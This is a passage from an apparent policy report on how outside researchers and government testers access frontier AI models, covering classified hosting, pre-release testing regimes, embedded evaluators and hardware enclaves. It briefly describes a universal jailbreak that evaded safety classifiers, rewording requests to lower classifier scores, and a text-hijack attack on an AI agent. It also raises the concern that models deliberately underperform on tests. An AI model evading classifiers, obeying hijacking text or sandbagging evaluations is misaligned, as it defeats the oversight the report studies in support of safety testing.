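A network without internet access also cuts off outside tools. The model can't search the web, and a researcher can't download missing software in the middle of an experiment. Someone has to bring it in, presumably after a security check. This would hinder interpretability researchers, who write and rewrite their own code, more than people who only ask the model questions.

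Clearances can also delay access. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos included figures for this delay in its announcement. It may have been short for most of Venado's users, because people who work on nuclear weapons need clearances anyway, but university performers would start without them. The lighter background check for Census data can take a few months, so a team with a one-year grant could spend much of it waiting for a stricter one.

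### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build a shared AI platform for American science. The program, called the Genesis Mission, aims to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade. Its platform would combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud services, federal data sets, AI models and robotic laboratories. Trump gave the department until August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific challenge.

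The text of the order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), leaves most of the rules on access for the Secretary of Energy to write:

- Standard agreements with outside partners have to cover the use of data and the sharing of models.
- Non-federal users of the data sets, models and computers have to meet uniform security standards and comply with classification, privacy and export-control law.
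- Everyone who seeks access has to pass vetting and authorization to "the highest standards".
- Separate policies have to settle who owns and may license inventions, and how to protect trade secrets.

The order sets no citizenship test, clearance level or time limit for decisions, and these details matter more to a university team than the general principles.

By late 2026 parts of the platform were running. In June NNSA (2026) presented Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle it had developed with AI, as the first tangible demonstration. In July the Department of Energy showed a video of the platform at a conference in Washington, and FedScoop reported that some of the audience were slightly disappointed that the demonstration was pre-recorded. The first funding round gave 342 laboratories, universities, companies and other organizations access to the American Science Cloud, the shared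 system underlying the platform, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*. By October the program had 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

Funding for the program was less settled. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that its director, Darío Gil, had spent months asking Congress for more money. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil also disputed reports that the office was diverting other research funds to Genesis.

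### Whether outside teams can reach the weights

Outside teams can use frontier models through Genesis only by sending them questions. American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* sets out the procedure. The leader of a first-phase project fills in a questionnaire about the resources the team needs. If the program approves, the team can use the models through a chat page or an API, up to a fixed allocation. Members sign on with their home institution's credentials. In May 2026, the system still admitted only the department's own laboratories, according to *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026).

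Childers, who works at Argonne National Laboratory, also says that the gateway connects to industry models through LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to many companies' models through one interface. The closed models may therefore never leave the companies' own clouds. Berkeley Lab, another of the department's laboratories, runs a separate gateway for its staff and tells them that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on commercial machines outside its network. Genesis may work differently, but leaving the models on outside machines is the simplest way to build such a service.

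The gateway's instructions describe no way to read activations, change a model's internals or obtain its weights. Genesis performers get about the same depth of access as NAIRR users with OpenAI credits. The planned features include tools for evaluating models, which safety researchers might find useful, but these may work only on outputs.

Another plan could lead to deeper access. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* promises frontier reasoning models tuned for the department and for NNSA. If "tuned" means fine-tuned, someone has to train a company's model on government data. The department could hold the weights and do the training itself, perhaps on Venado, or the company could do the training and keep the weights. The government would gain a facility that it could later open to performers only if the department held the weights.

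The department also wants to build open-weight models and asked researchers and companies for ideas in August, according to *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026). Performers could study the internals of these models without a guarded facility, but they couldn't use them to study behavior that only stronger closed models show.

### OpenAI's terms for other countries

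OpenAI has also written a security policy for deployments abroad under its OpenAI for Countries program. It promises that each person will need its approval to access its models or information systems, and that it will continue to monitor those people afterwards. OpenAI would assess the risks of each new model before deployment, and it accepts that some advanced models may be too risky to deploy in some places. The policy also includes security features built into the hardware and measures against insider threats.

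The government investigates the people who work beside the weights at Los Alamos, but OpenAI wants the final say over who does this work abroad, probably because it has less reason to rely on a foreign government's checks. A foreign public agency would then find it hard to act as an independent host, since OpenAI could refuse anyone it disliked. OpenAI's policy is a statement of principles, so it is weaker evidence than a working installation like Venado.

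### Objections

One worry is that the government will come to depend on its suppliers. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) reports that companies contribute to Genesis in the hope of later revenue. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are contributing $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). That is about 15 times the $159 million in second-phase awards that the department announced the same day (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). By the time the credits run out, researchers may have built their work around one company's model. Grider told Vox it was surprising "how fast people became dependent" on o3 at Los Alamos.

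Having several suppliers makes the laboratory less vulnerable to a dispute with any one of them, and the planned open-weight models would too. Holding the weights also helps, because a company can switch off an API during a dispute but can't remotely switch off a model running on Venado's classified network. The laboratory would still need the company for the next model, and their agreement might require the laboratory to stop using the old one. Local weights therefore protect experiments already under way better than they protect a long research program.

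An older answer to dependence is for the government to pay for the expensive machine and share it. An official interviewed by Los Alamos National Laboratory recalled that after the Second World War no university could afford the giant machines that particle physics needed, so the Atomic Energy Commission paid for facilities such as the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. A public facility for frontier models could work in a similar way, but it would still depend on a company for the weights.

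Secrecy makes outside scrutiny harder. Seven of the 26 challenges first published for Genesis concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. A safety researcher who found a flaw in a model on a classified network might get permission to publish it only after a delay, or not at all. Outsiders would still be unable to repeat a classified experiment, even though Trump's order requires an annual report to the president covering publications and measurable advances, and Los Alamos planned its second new machine for more open work.

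Some experts worry about too little secrecy instead. Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who once worked at Livermore, told Scientific American that faster science could produce dangerous results, such as a route to a biological weapon. Sokhansanj wants Genesis to spend some of its resources on countermeasures and on cybersecurity to keep hackers from stealing such findings. The department and the two laboratories that the magazine contacted did not respond. Both concerns are reasonable, but they apply to different experiments. A host could sort projects by subject before they start, because results on how to make a pathogen need protection and results on how often a model deceives its users usually don't.

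Foreign researchers stand to lose the most access, because US security clearances normally go only to citizens. A classified host would exclude many researchers at American universities and nearly everyone abroad. The unclassified parts of Genesis are more open in principle. Trump told the White House science adviser to seek international collaboration, but only "to the extent appropriate", and export-control law can restrict what a foreign scientist may see even inside the United States. A funding agency that put its only copy of a model on a classified network would lose foreign researchers whom NAIRR can already serve.

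## Government testing of unreleased models

The o3 model that OpenAI installed at Los Alamos was already on sale to the public. Government testers want access to models before release, while developers can still fix them or hold them back. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this work. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was responsible for it until the National Security Agency (NSA) took a leading role in 2026. AISI and CAISI have relied on developers' consent. As far as anyone has disclosed, the weights of the closed models they tested stayed on machines that the developers controlled.

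### What the two institutes could reach

NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for making the tests public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In September 2025 both companies described what the testers had received. Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI prototypes of its safeguards and several configurations of its models, from unprotected to fully protected. The testers could also see the scores from its classifiers, which are separate programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content.

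If a tester using the ordinary product asks for help with a pathogen and doesn't get it, the tester can't tell whether the model refused or a classifier blocked its answer, or whether the model knew anything useful. The unprotected version shows what the model knows. The classifier's score shows how close the request came to getting through, so the tester can keep rewording the request to lower the score.

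Anthropic credited the testers with finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets many kinds of forbidden answers. The jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response. OpenAI gave AISI similar help with testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, including access to the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

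CAISI's best-known result came from testing ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. CAISI got early access to the product and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that OpenAI's engineers had at first thought useless to an attacker. When CAISI combined them with text that hijacks the agent, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

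The companies wrote these accounts themselves, and nobody repeated the tests with ordinary access to see what testers would have missed. The jailbreak is fair evidence that deeper access helps, because unprotected versions and classifier scores are useful for attacking a classifier. The ChatGPT Agent attack is better evidence for the value of skilled testers than for the value of deeper access.

Neither company mentioned letting the institutes read a model's activations or change its weights, so they described grey-box access at most. This access helps with measuring what a model can do when it tries, but it is less useful when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Interpretability researchers hope to find signs of deliberate underperformance in the activations.

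The work on safeguards lasted months. Evaluators get much less time with finished models. For example, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5.

### Washington's request to hold models back from Britain

On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI has usually tested such models before public release. This time, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico story summarized in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior official explained that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Kelly notes that this was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

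Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that the companies did not object and that Anthropic limited AISI's access to another new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and would again let developers give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news but included no comment from the White House or either company.

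The interruption lasted less than three weeks in public, long enough for AISI to miss the pre-release period for at least some models. The ability to cut off a user protected Anthropic when contractors got hold of an API key, but it also lets a third party cut off a tester. Having its own copies of older models would have helped AISI only a little, because it could have kept studying those but would still have needed someone to send the new ones.

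### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order behind the current US review on June 2, 2026. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. Tom's Hardware reports that Trump abandoned that draft in May and later signed one with a 30-day limit.

The text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to build two things. One is a classified set of tests for how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. The other is a voluntary framework through which a developer can:

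- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order. Because the tests are classified, a developer can't work out in advance whether its model will meet the threshold.

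Developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking (Breaking Defense, 2026), since the NSA can test any model that is on sale. But the order gives the government no power to make a developer hand over an unreleased model, and it expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release.

On August 3, a White House official said the voluntary AI safety tests were final but gave no details of how the government would measure or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about the tests the next day. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems.

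The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner asks, among other things, which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participating companies, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

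The government also has not published where the tests run. Under the order, access comes with "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Either an API on the developer's servers or a copy of the weights on an NSA network could meet that description. The NSA has a reason to prefer its own network, because running classified tests through a company's API would send the questions to the company's machines. A developer could avoid handing over a copy by building its own classified facility, but that would be slow and expensive.

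University researchers have no defined role in the arrangement. The government may share its assessments with researchers "as appropriate", and early access goes to partners chosen for cybersecurity. The order sets no public criteria for choosing those partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that NIST set them.

### How voluntary it is

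Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models from the market, according to Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). Later in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), this confirmed that the voluntary program was really a compulsory approval system. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reported that in July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

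The order does not authorize the government to withdraw a model, so the pressure came from elsewhere in the government. Developers that saw Anthropic lose two products have a good reason to volunteer for testing. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how that episode affects companies' compliance. It also warns that a voluntary program does not cover developers that decline to join, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

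### Three legal routes, and the copies they create

Testing at the developer's site has so far been based mainly on company commitments and contracts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". Evaluators working on site need no new copy of the weights, but their access increases the number of people who might steal the existing one.

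Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the developer complies with the law when the developer's documents are not enough. The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Its request must give reasons and a deadline. A developer that fails to provide access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

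The article mentions source code but not weights. Access through an API creates no copy of the weights, and "further appropriate technical means" could cover a secure room at the developer's site with access to the model's internals. The Commission might argue that the phrase also covers a transfer of the weights, but a developer would have a strong reply, since testers can get nearly everything a copy offers without a transfer. The Act's duties apply mainly to models placed on the European market, so the Commission's power under the article is better suited to models already on sale than to unreleased ones.

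Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to supply what the program needs on request, which may include the training data, the code and "model weights or other adjustable parameters". A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day if it deployed the model anyway.

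The senators' letter to Meta had asked about a sandbox on the company's own systems, but their bill would let the department take a copy of the model's weights. The department could ask for less, but each request for the weights would create a new copy.

| Route | Who can insist on access | New copy of the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at the developer's site | Nobody, unless Congress makes it a duty | No |
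| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody, on paper | Undisclosed |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission | Not through an API; the wording does not mention weights |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The Department of Energy | Yes, if the department requests the weights |

The risk added by a government copy depends on how long the government keeps it. If a second host had a hypothetical 2% yearly chance of a leak, a copy erased after 30 days would add only 1 − 0.98^(30/365), or about 0.17%. But a testing program would handle many models. If five developers each sent four models a year for 30 days, the facility would hold between one and two of them on an average day. If it kept every model for later comparison, it would have twenty after a year, and an intruder could steal them all in one break-in.

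The Congressional Research Service raises a related concern that, under the executive order, federal systems would attract attackers even if they held no model weights, because they would collect sensitive details of many companies' models and their weaknesses.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On November 30, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. The embedded evaluators come from the September essay, which compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. They would see much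 more than an institute does through an API in the last weeks before a release.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from the nonprofit METR was getting employee-like access. A METR staff member had earlier attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

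The first results appeared on November 5. METR had used a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and extensive other nonpublic data to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). An outside tester could hardly have reached that judgment from the models' answers alone, because it concerns what happens inside the company.

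Anthropic had the right to remove nonpublic information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions, report that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

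Before METR's team started, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic, and had only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges contrasts this with financial auditing, where the rules would require an auditor with such ties to step aside.

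Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei setting the terms. Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself. The November outline partly answers this objection by calling for legislation, but people outside Anthropic received it coolly, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

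Anthropic's legislative framework from June 2026, summarized in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would do more to ensure evaluators' independence than the company's arrangement with METR does. It would require each frontier developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. The Decoder reports that it also proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to prevent companies from shopping for the most lenient one. Anthropic currently chooses its own evaluators. Assigning them would address the risk of a company picking a friendly one, but not the social ties in a field where most of the experts know each other.

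### Depth, theft and control

Good evidence supports testers' complaint that their access is too shallow and too short. Two companies have written that the institutes worked more effectively when they had model versions without safeguards and internal information. METR's closer examination led it to disagree with Anthropic on a point that a week of prompting would not have raised. The order's 30-day limit is slightly longer than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, but it is a maximum, and NSA testers looking for cyber capabilities may not spend any of it on deception or biology. Access is also not enough by itself. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

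Although the risk of theft is a strong reason not to give testers a copy of a model's weights, it is only a weak reason to deny them deeper access on the company's own machines. There is no public report of anyone stealing weights through AISI or CAISI, which proves little because neither is known to have held any. Still, useful government testing went ahead for years without creating copies. Evaluators who work inside a company do bring an insider risk. Anthropic's security standard doesn't cover its own sophisticated insiders, and a METR employee with access to systems that process the weights would fall into the same gap. But evaluators don't need such access to read most of what they need, such as logs, test results and plans. Hardware enclaves may eventually let outsiders run the tests that do require it.

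Anthropic made its redactions to protect algorithmic insights and other commercial information, not to prevent the theft of weights. A published report can reveal such information however well the facility guards the weights, so some secrecy is reasonable even if the weights are perfectly safe. But outsiders will find it hard to judge how much is reasonable, because the host decides what counts as sensitive and readers can't see what it removed.

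Fears that the host controls the findings are partly justified. Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing an unwelcome conclusion, but readers have to take much of that conclusion on trust. An evaluator that can lose its access at any time may also avoid the questions most likely to annoy its host, and a list of redactions would not show this. One report from the first weeks of the arrangement is not enough to tell whether METR does this.

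Moving the tests to a government facility would not remove the problem. The NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that this process has no outside check, and would have federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory do the assessment, while the agencies kept the final decision. Those centers have secure facilities and don't need developers' money, but they depend on the Defense Department for funding. A classified test can also hide more from the public than Anthropic's redactions did, since METR could at least describe what was missing.

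Commenting on a proposal to build a market of private assessors, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) thought a government-run service could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. It also warned that a requirement to test before release works only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every model. A government that wants deep access therefore has to pay for people who can use it, wherever the weights are.

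## Hardware enclaves for outside evaluators

AI companies restrict outside testers partly because they fear that deeper access would help someone steal a model. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, set up a taskforce to work out which kinds of access create which risks. The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025. Its May 2026 report draws on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies.

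### Which access is most dangerous

The report by Hurel and colleagues includes a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. "High" means the access is the main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means it makes the harm noticeably easier, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. The table shows part of the matrix, with a dash where they saw no link.

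| Access | Stealing the model | Tampering with it | Getting around safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Seeing evaluation results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |

Hurel and colleagues consider changing a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, because an attacker could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave). They consider asking the model questions and seeing evaluation results the least dangerous, but not harmless, since leaked results can show an attacker where a model's defenses are weak.

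The order is different for theft alone, where reading internals is rated higher than changing them. The theft column is more useful to a host mainly worried about losing the weights. If a performer alters a temporary copy, the host can delete it before anyone else uses it, but the host can't delete what a performer has reconstructed elsewhere from the internals.

The ratings are expert judgment, informed by research and known incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They do not estimate how often anything goes wrong. Even the ranking is rough, since access to a model's settings received no high rating but isn't among the kinds of access the report identifies as safest.

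Google funded the work, though the report says its views are not necessarily Google's. One of the report's recommendations against theft is to keep weights in hardware enclaves, which Google rents out through its cloud. RAND had already recommended enclaves in 2024, so the taskforce is not the only source of this advice.

### How an enclave runs a test

Suppose an evaluator has a secret set of questions and a developer has a secret model. If the evaluator sends the questions through an API, the developer can see them, and they may end up in the next model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. If the developer instead sends the weights to the evaluator, it loses control of that copy.

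A hardware enclave lets both sides put their secrets into a machine that neither can look inside. The steps below combine the procedure of Trask and colleagues with a design from *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key. The encrypted file can sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. Both sides read the code of the program that will run and agree on the result it will release. Ideally, each also builds the program from the source code and checks that the two versions match exactly.
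3. The processor starts the enclave and creates a temporary key that encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The machine's operator sees only scrambled data.
4. As each layer of software loads, the processor computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The signed report is the attestation.
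5. The developer's key server compares the hashes with the expected ones. If they match, it sends the key for the weights in a form that only this enclave can unlock. The evaluator makes the same comparison before sending the questions.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and the questions, runs the test and releases the agreed result. Then it shuts down, which destroys the temporary key.

The attestation R can be written as

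R = Signₛ(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ, N, P).

Here s is the chip's signing key and h₁ to hₙ are the hashes of the n layers of software. N is a random number that the developer or evaluator just chose, so nobody can reuse an old attestation from a machine that has since changed. P is a public key that the enclave created when it started. Anyone can encrypt a message with P, but only the enclave can decrypt it, so a thief who records the traffic can't recover the weights or the key that decrypts them.

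A large model also needs accelerators, the specialized chips that do most of the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 was the first accelerator with its own enclave features. The main processor encrypts the data it sends to the accelerator, which decrypts it on arrival. Encrypting and decrypting this data causes most of the slowdown from using an enclave.

### What each side still has to trust

If the enclave works as intended, the evaluator gets the agreed scores or answers and never sees the weights. The developer learns what kind of test ran but not the questions. The cloud company that owns the machine can see how much encrypted data moves and when.

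Everyone still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Someone who obtained a chip's signing key could sign a false attestation, and the chip's lowest layers of software are closed to inspection. Trask and colleagues conclude that an enclave still requires trust. It protects its users as long as the cloud company and the manufacturer don't work together against them.

An attestation also proves only which program is running, not that it is safe. A bug could leak the weights from a genuine enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that old versions remain dangerous after the developer fixes such a bug. If the key server still accepts the old program's hashes, an attacker can start that version, receive the key and exploit the known flaw.

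The key server is also a target. The cloud company's key service is the most convenient choice, but an attacker who takes over the developer's cloud administrator account could edit the service's rules and decrypt the weights without using an enclave. Running the server on the developer's own machines avoids this, but such a server is hard to build well. A third option is to create the key inside an enclave and never let it leave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this.

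Letting a developer and an evaluator read each other's code is a problem when the code is a trade secret. A developer's program for running its model may reveal the model's architecture. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. A hidden line could multiply two matrices but couldn't open a network connection. The evaluator would then know that the developer's hidden code can't send the questions anywhere, even without knowing what that code calculates.

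*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs safety tests in Amazon's enclaves and publishes the signed results in a public registry. Customers could then check, without taking part in the tests, that the model they are using is the one that was audited.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

In 2024 OpenMined tried the procedure with staff from the UK's AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that, to their knowledge, this was the first practical test of H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation between two organizations.

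For the test, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, as a stand-in for its own models, and AISI supplied five rows of a public biology data set. A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and data. Both organizations then reviewed and signed the code, and it ran on a rented machine in Microsoft's cloud. OpenMined's PySyft software handled the submissions and approvals.

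Writing and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%, and people spent the rest reaching agreement.

This pace is tolerable for an evaluator who runs one carefully planned test, but it would badly slow an interpretability researcher who changes the experiment after every result. Ten versions in a day would take 4.7 hours of calls, and lawyers and security staff would presumably need longer for a model worth stealing. The two sides could save time by approving a general tool once, such as one that reads any layer's output on any prompt, but they would then have to consider everything the tool could export.

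The researcher in the trial could see GPT-2's entire architecture, which would be a problem with a secret model. The team hoped to hide the architecture in future, perhaps with NNsight, the software behind NDIF.

### The first test with real secrets

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of double-blind AI evaluation. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that Google could not see the evaluators' questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

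The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with questions from the benchmark group MLCommons that no model had processed before. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangerous subjects. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test of whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial was not such an evaluation because its materials were public.

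The technical report is more cautious than the announcement. According to the report, Google's software for running the model contained proprietary parts that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code or hold it to an approved list. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

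These gaps mainly weaken the protection of the questions, because AVERI was trying to hide them from Google but had to trust Google on several points. The gaps hardly affect the weights, which stayed in Google's cloud throughout. Google had little reason to cheat in a public demonstration, but an evaluator with a more sensitive test, such as one built on classified information, might not accept the same terms.

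*OpenPcc* (2026) makes a similar complaint about Private AI Compute, a separate Google service that uses enclaves to protect customers' data. The service's security is hard to verify because Google has published neither the source code nor the finished program.

The test was also small, running on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A 2-terabyte model would need at least 25 H100s just to hold its weights. Flash Lite is a lightweight model, although Google calls it "frontier class", and Hurel and colleagues had already used Gemini 3.1 Pro as their example of a frontier model in May. The evaluators had black-box access, meaning they sent prompts and judged the answers. Trask and colleagues plan to connect many machines next. The 2024 team had warned that this creates a new risk, because the timing of messages between accelerators could reveal information about the model.

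Government testers may start using hardware enclaves. NIST, which houses CAISI, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the model's developer and the owner of the test data.

### Reading activations inside an enclave

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues for giving outside evaluators secure access to a model's internals. In 2026, Farrell's organization, the Brussels policy think tank Pour Demain, tried out white-box tools in an enclave run by Tinfoil, which sells enclave computing.

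*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), by two Tinfoil employees, measured how much an enclave slows work on a model. The test ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 accelerators. The enclave made ordinary use of the model 6.7% slower. It made work with vllm-lens, a free program from AISI that copies out a model's activations while it runs, 33.4% slower. A performer with 1,000 hours of machine time in the enclave would get through about as much vllm-lens work as 750 hours would allow without it.

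The difference comes from a shortcut called CUDA Graphs. To produce one token, the main processor normally sends the accelerator hundreds of separate instructions. With the shortcut, the accelerator records the sequence once and then replays it on a single instruction. But vllm-lens runs small pieces of code on the main processor between the model's layers, and a replay skips them. The tool therefore has to switch the shortcut off, so the two chips go back to exchanging hundreds of messages per token. Inside an enclave, encryption adds overhead to each exchange.

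McCann-Sayles and Verma checked this explanation by switching the shortcut off without attaching the tool. They give times in seconds for these tests, apparently for a different model.

| Setup | Without enclave | With enclave | Slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, shortcut on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Shortcut off, no research tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Shortcut off, vllm-lens attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

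Losing the shortcut accounts for nearly all of the extra slowdown, since attaching the tool adds only about five percentage points. The first column shows that switching the shortcut off makes the model about 3.5 times slower even without an enclave. A performer using vllm-lens has already accepted that delay, and the enclave adds about a third to it.

Tinfoil suggests turning the shortcut off only for the layers a researcher wants to read. This should reduce both overheads, but Tinfoil has not built it yet. Tinfoil sells the product, so it has an interest in showing that the slowdown is acceptable. Its explanation is still convincing, because the middle row of the table isolates the cause and anyone with the same hardware could repeat the test.

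Other measurements of ordinary use on the same generation of accelerators agree with the lower figure. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found slowdowns below 7% for most typical queries, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Results for the newer Blackwell generation conflict. NVIDIA reports minimal slowdowns, but a study hosted by Phala, another seller of enclave computing, measured losses on NVIDIA's B300 of 13–22% for models that use all their parameters for every token, and up to 25% for models that use only some. The accelerators have sped up more than the encrypted connection, so the connection now takes a larger share of the time. Phala has no obvious reason to exaggerate a drawback of its own product, so the higher figures are hard to dismiss. Losses on these chips might be even larger for white-box tools.

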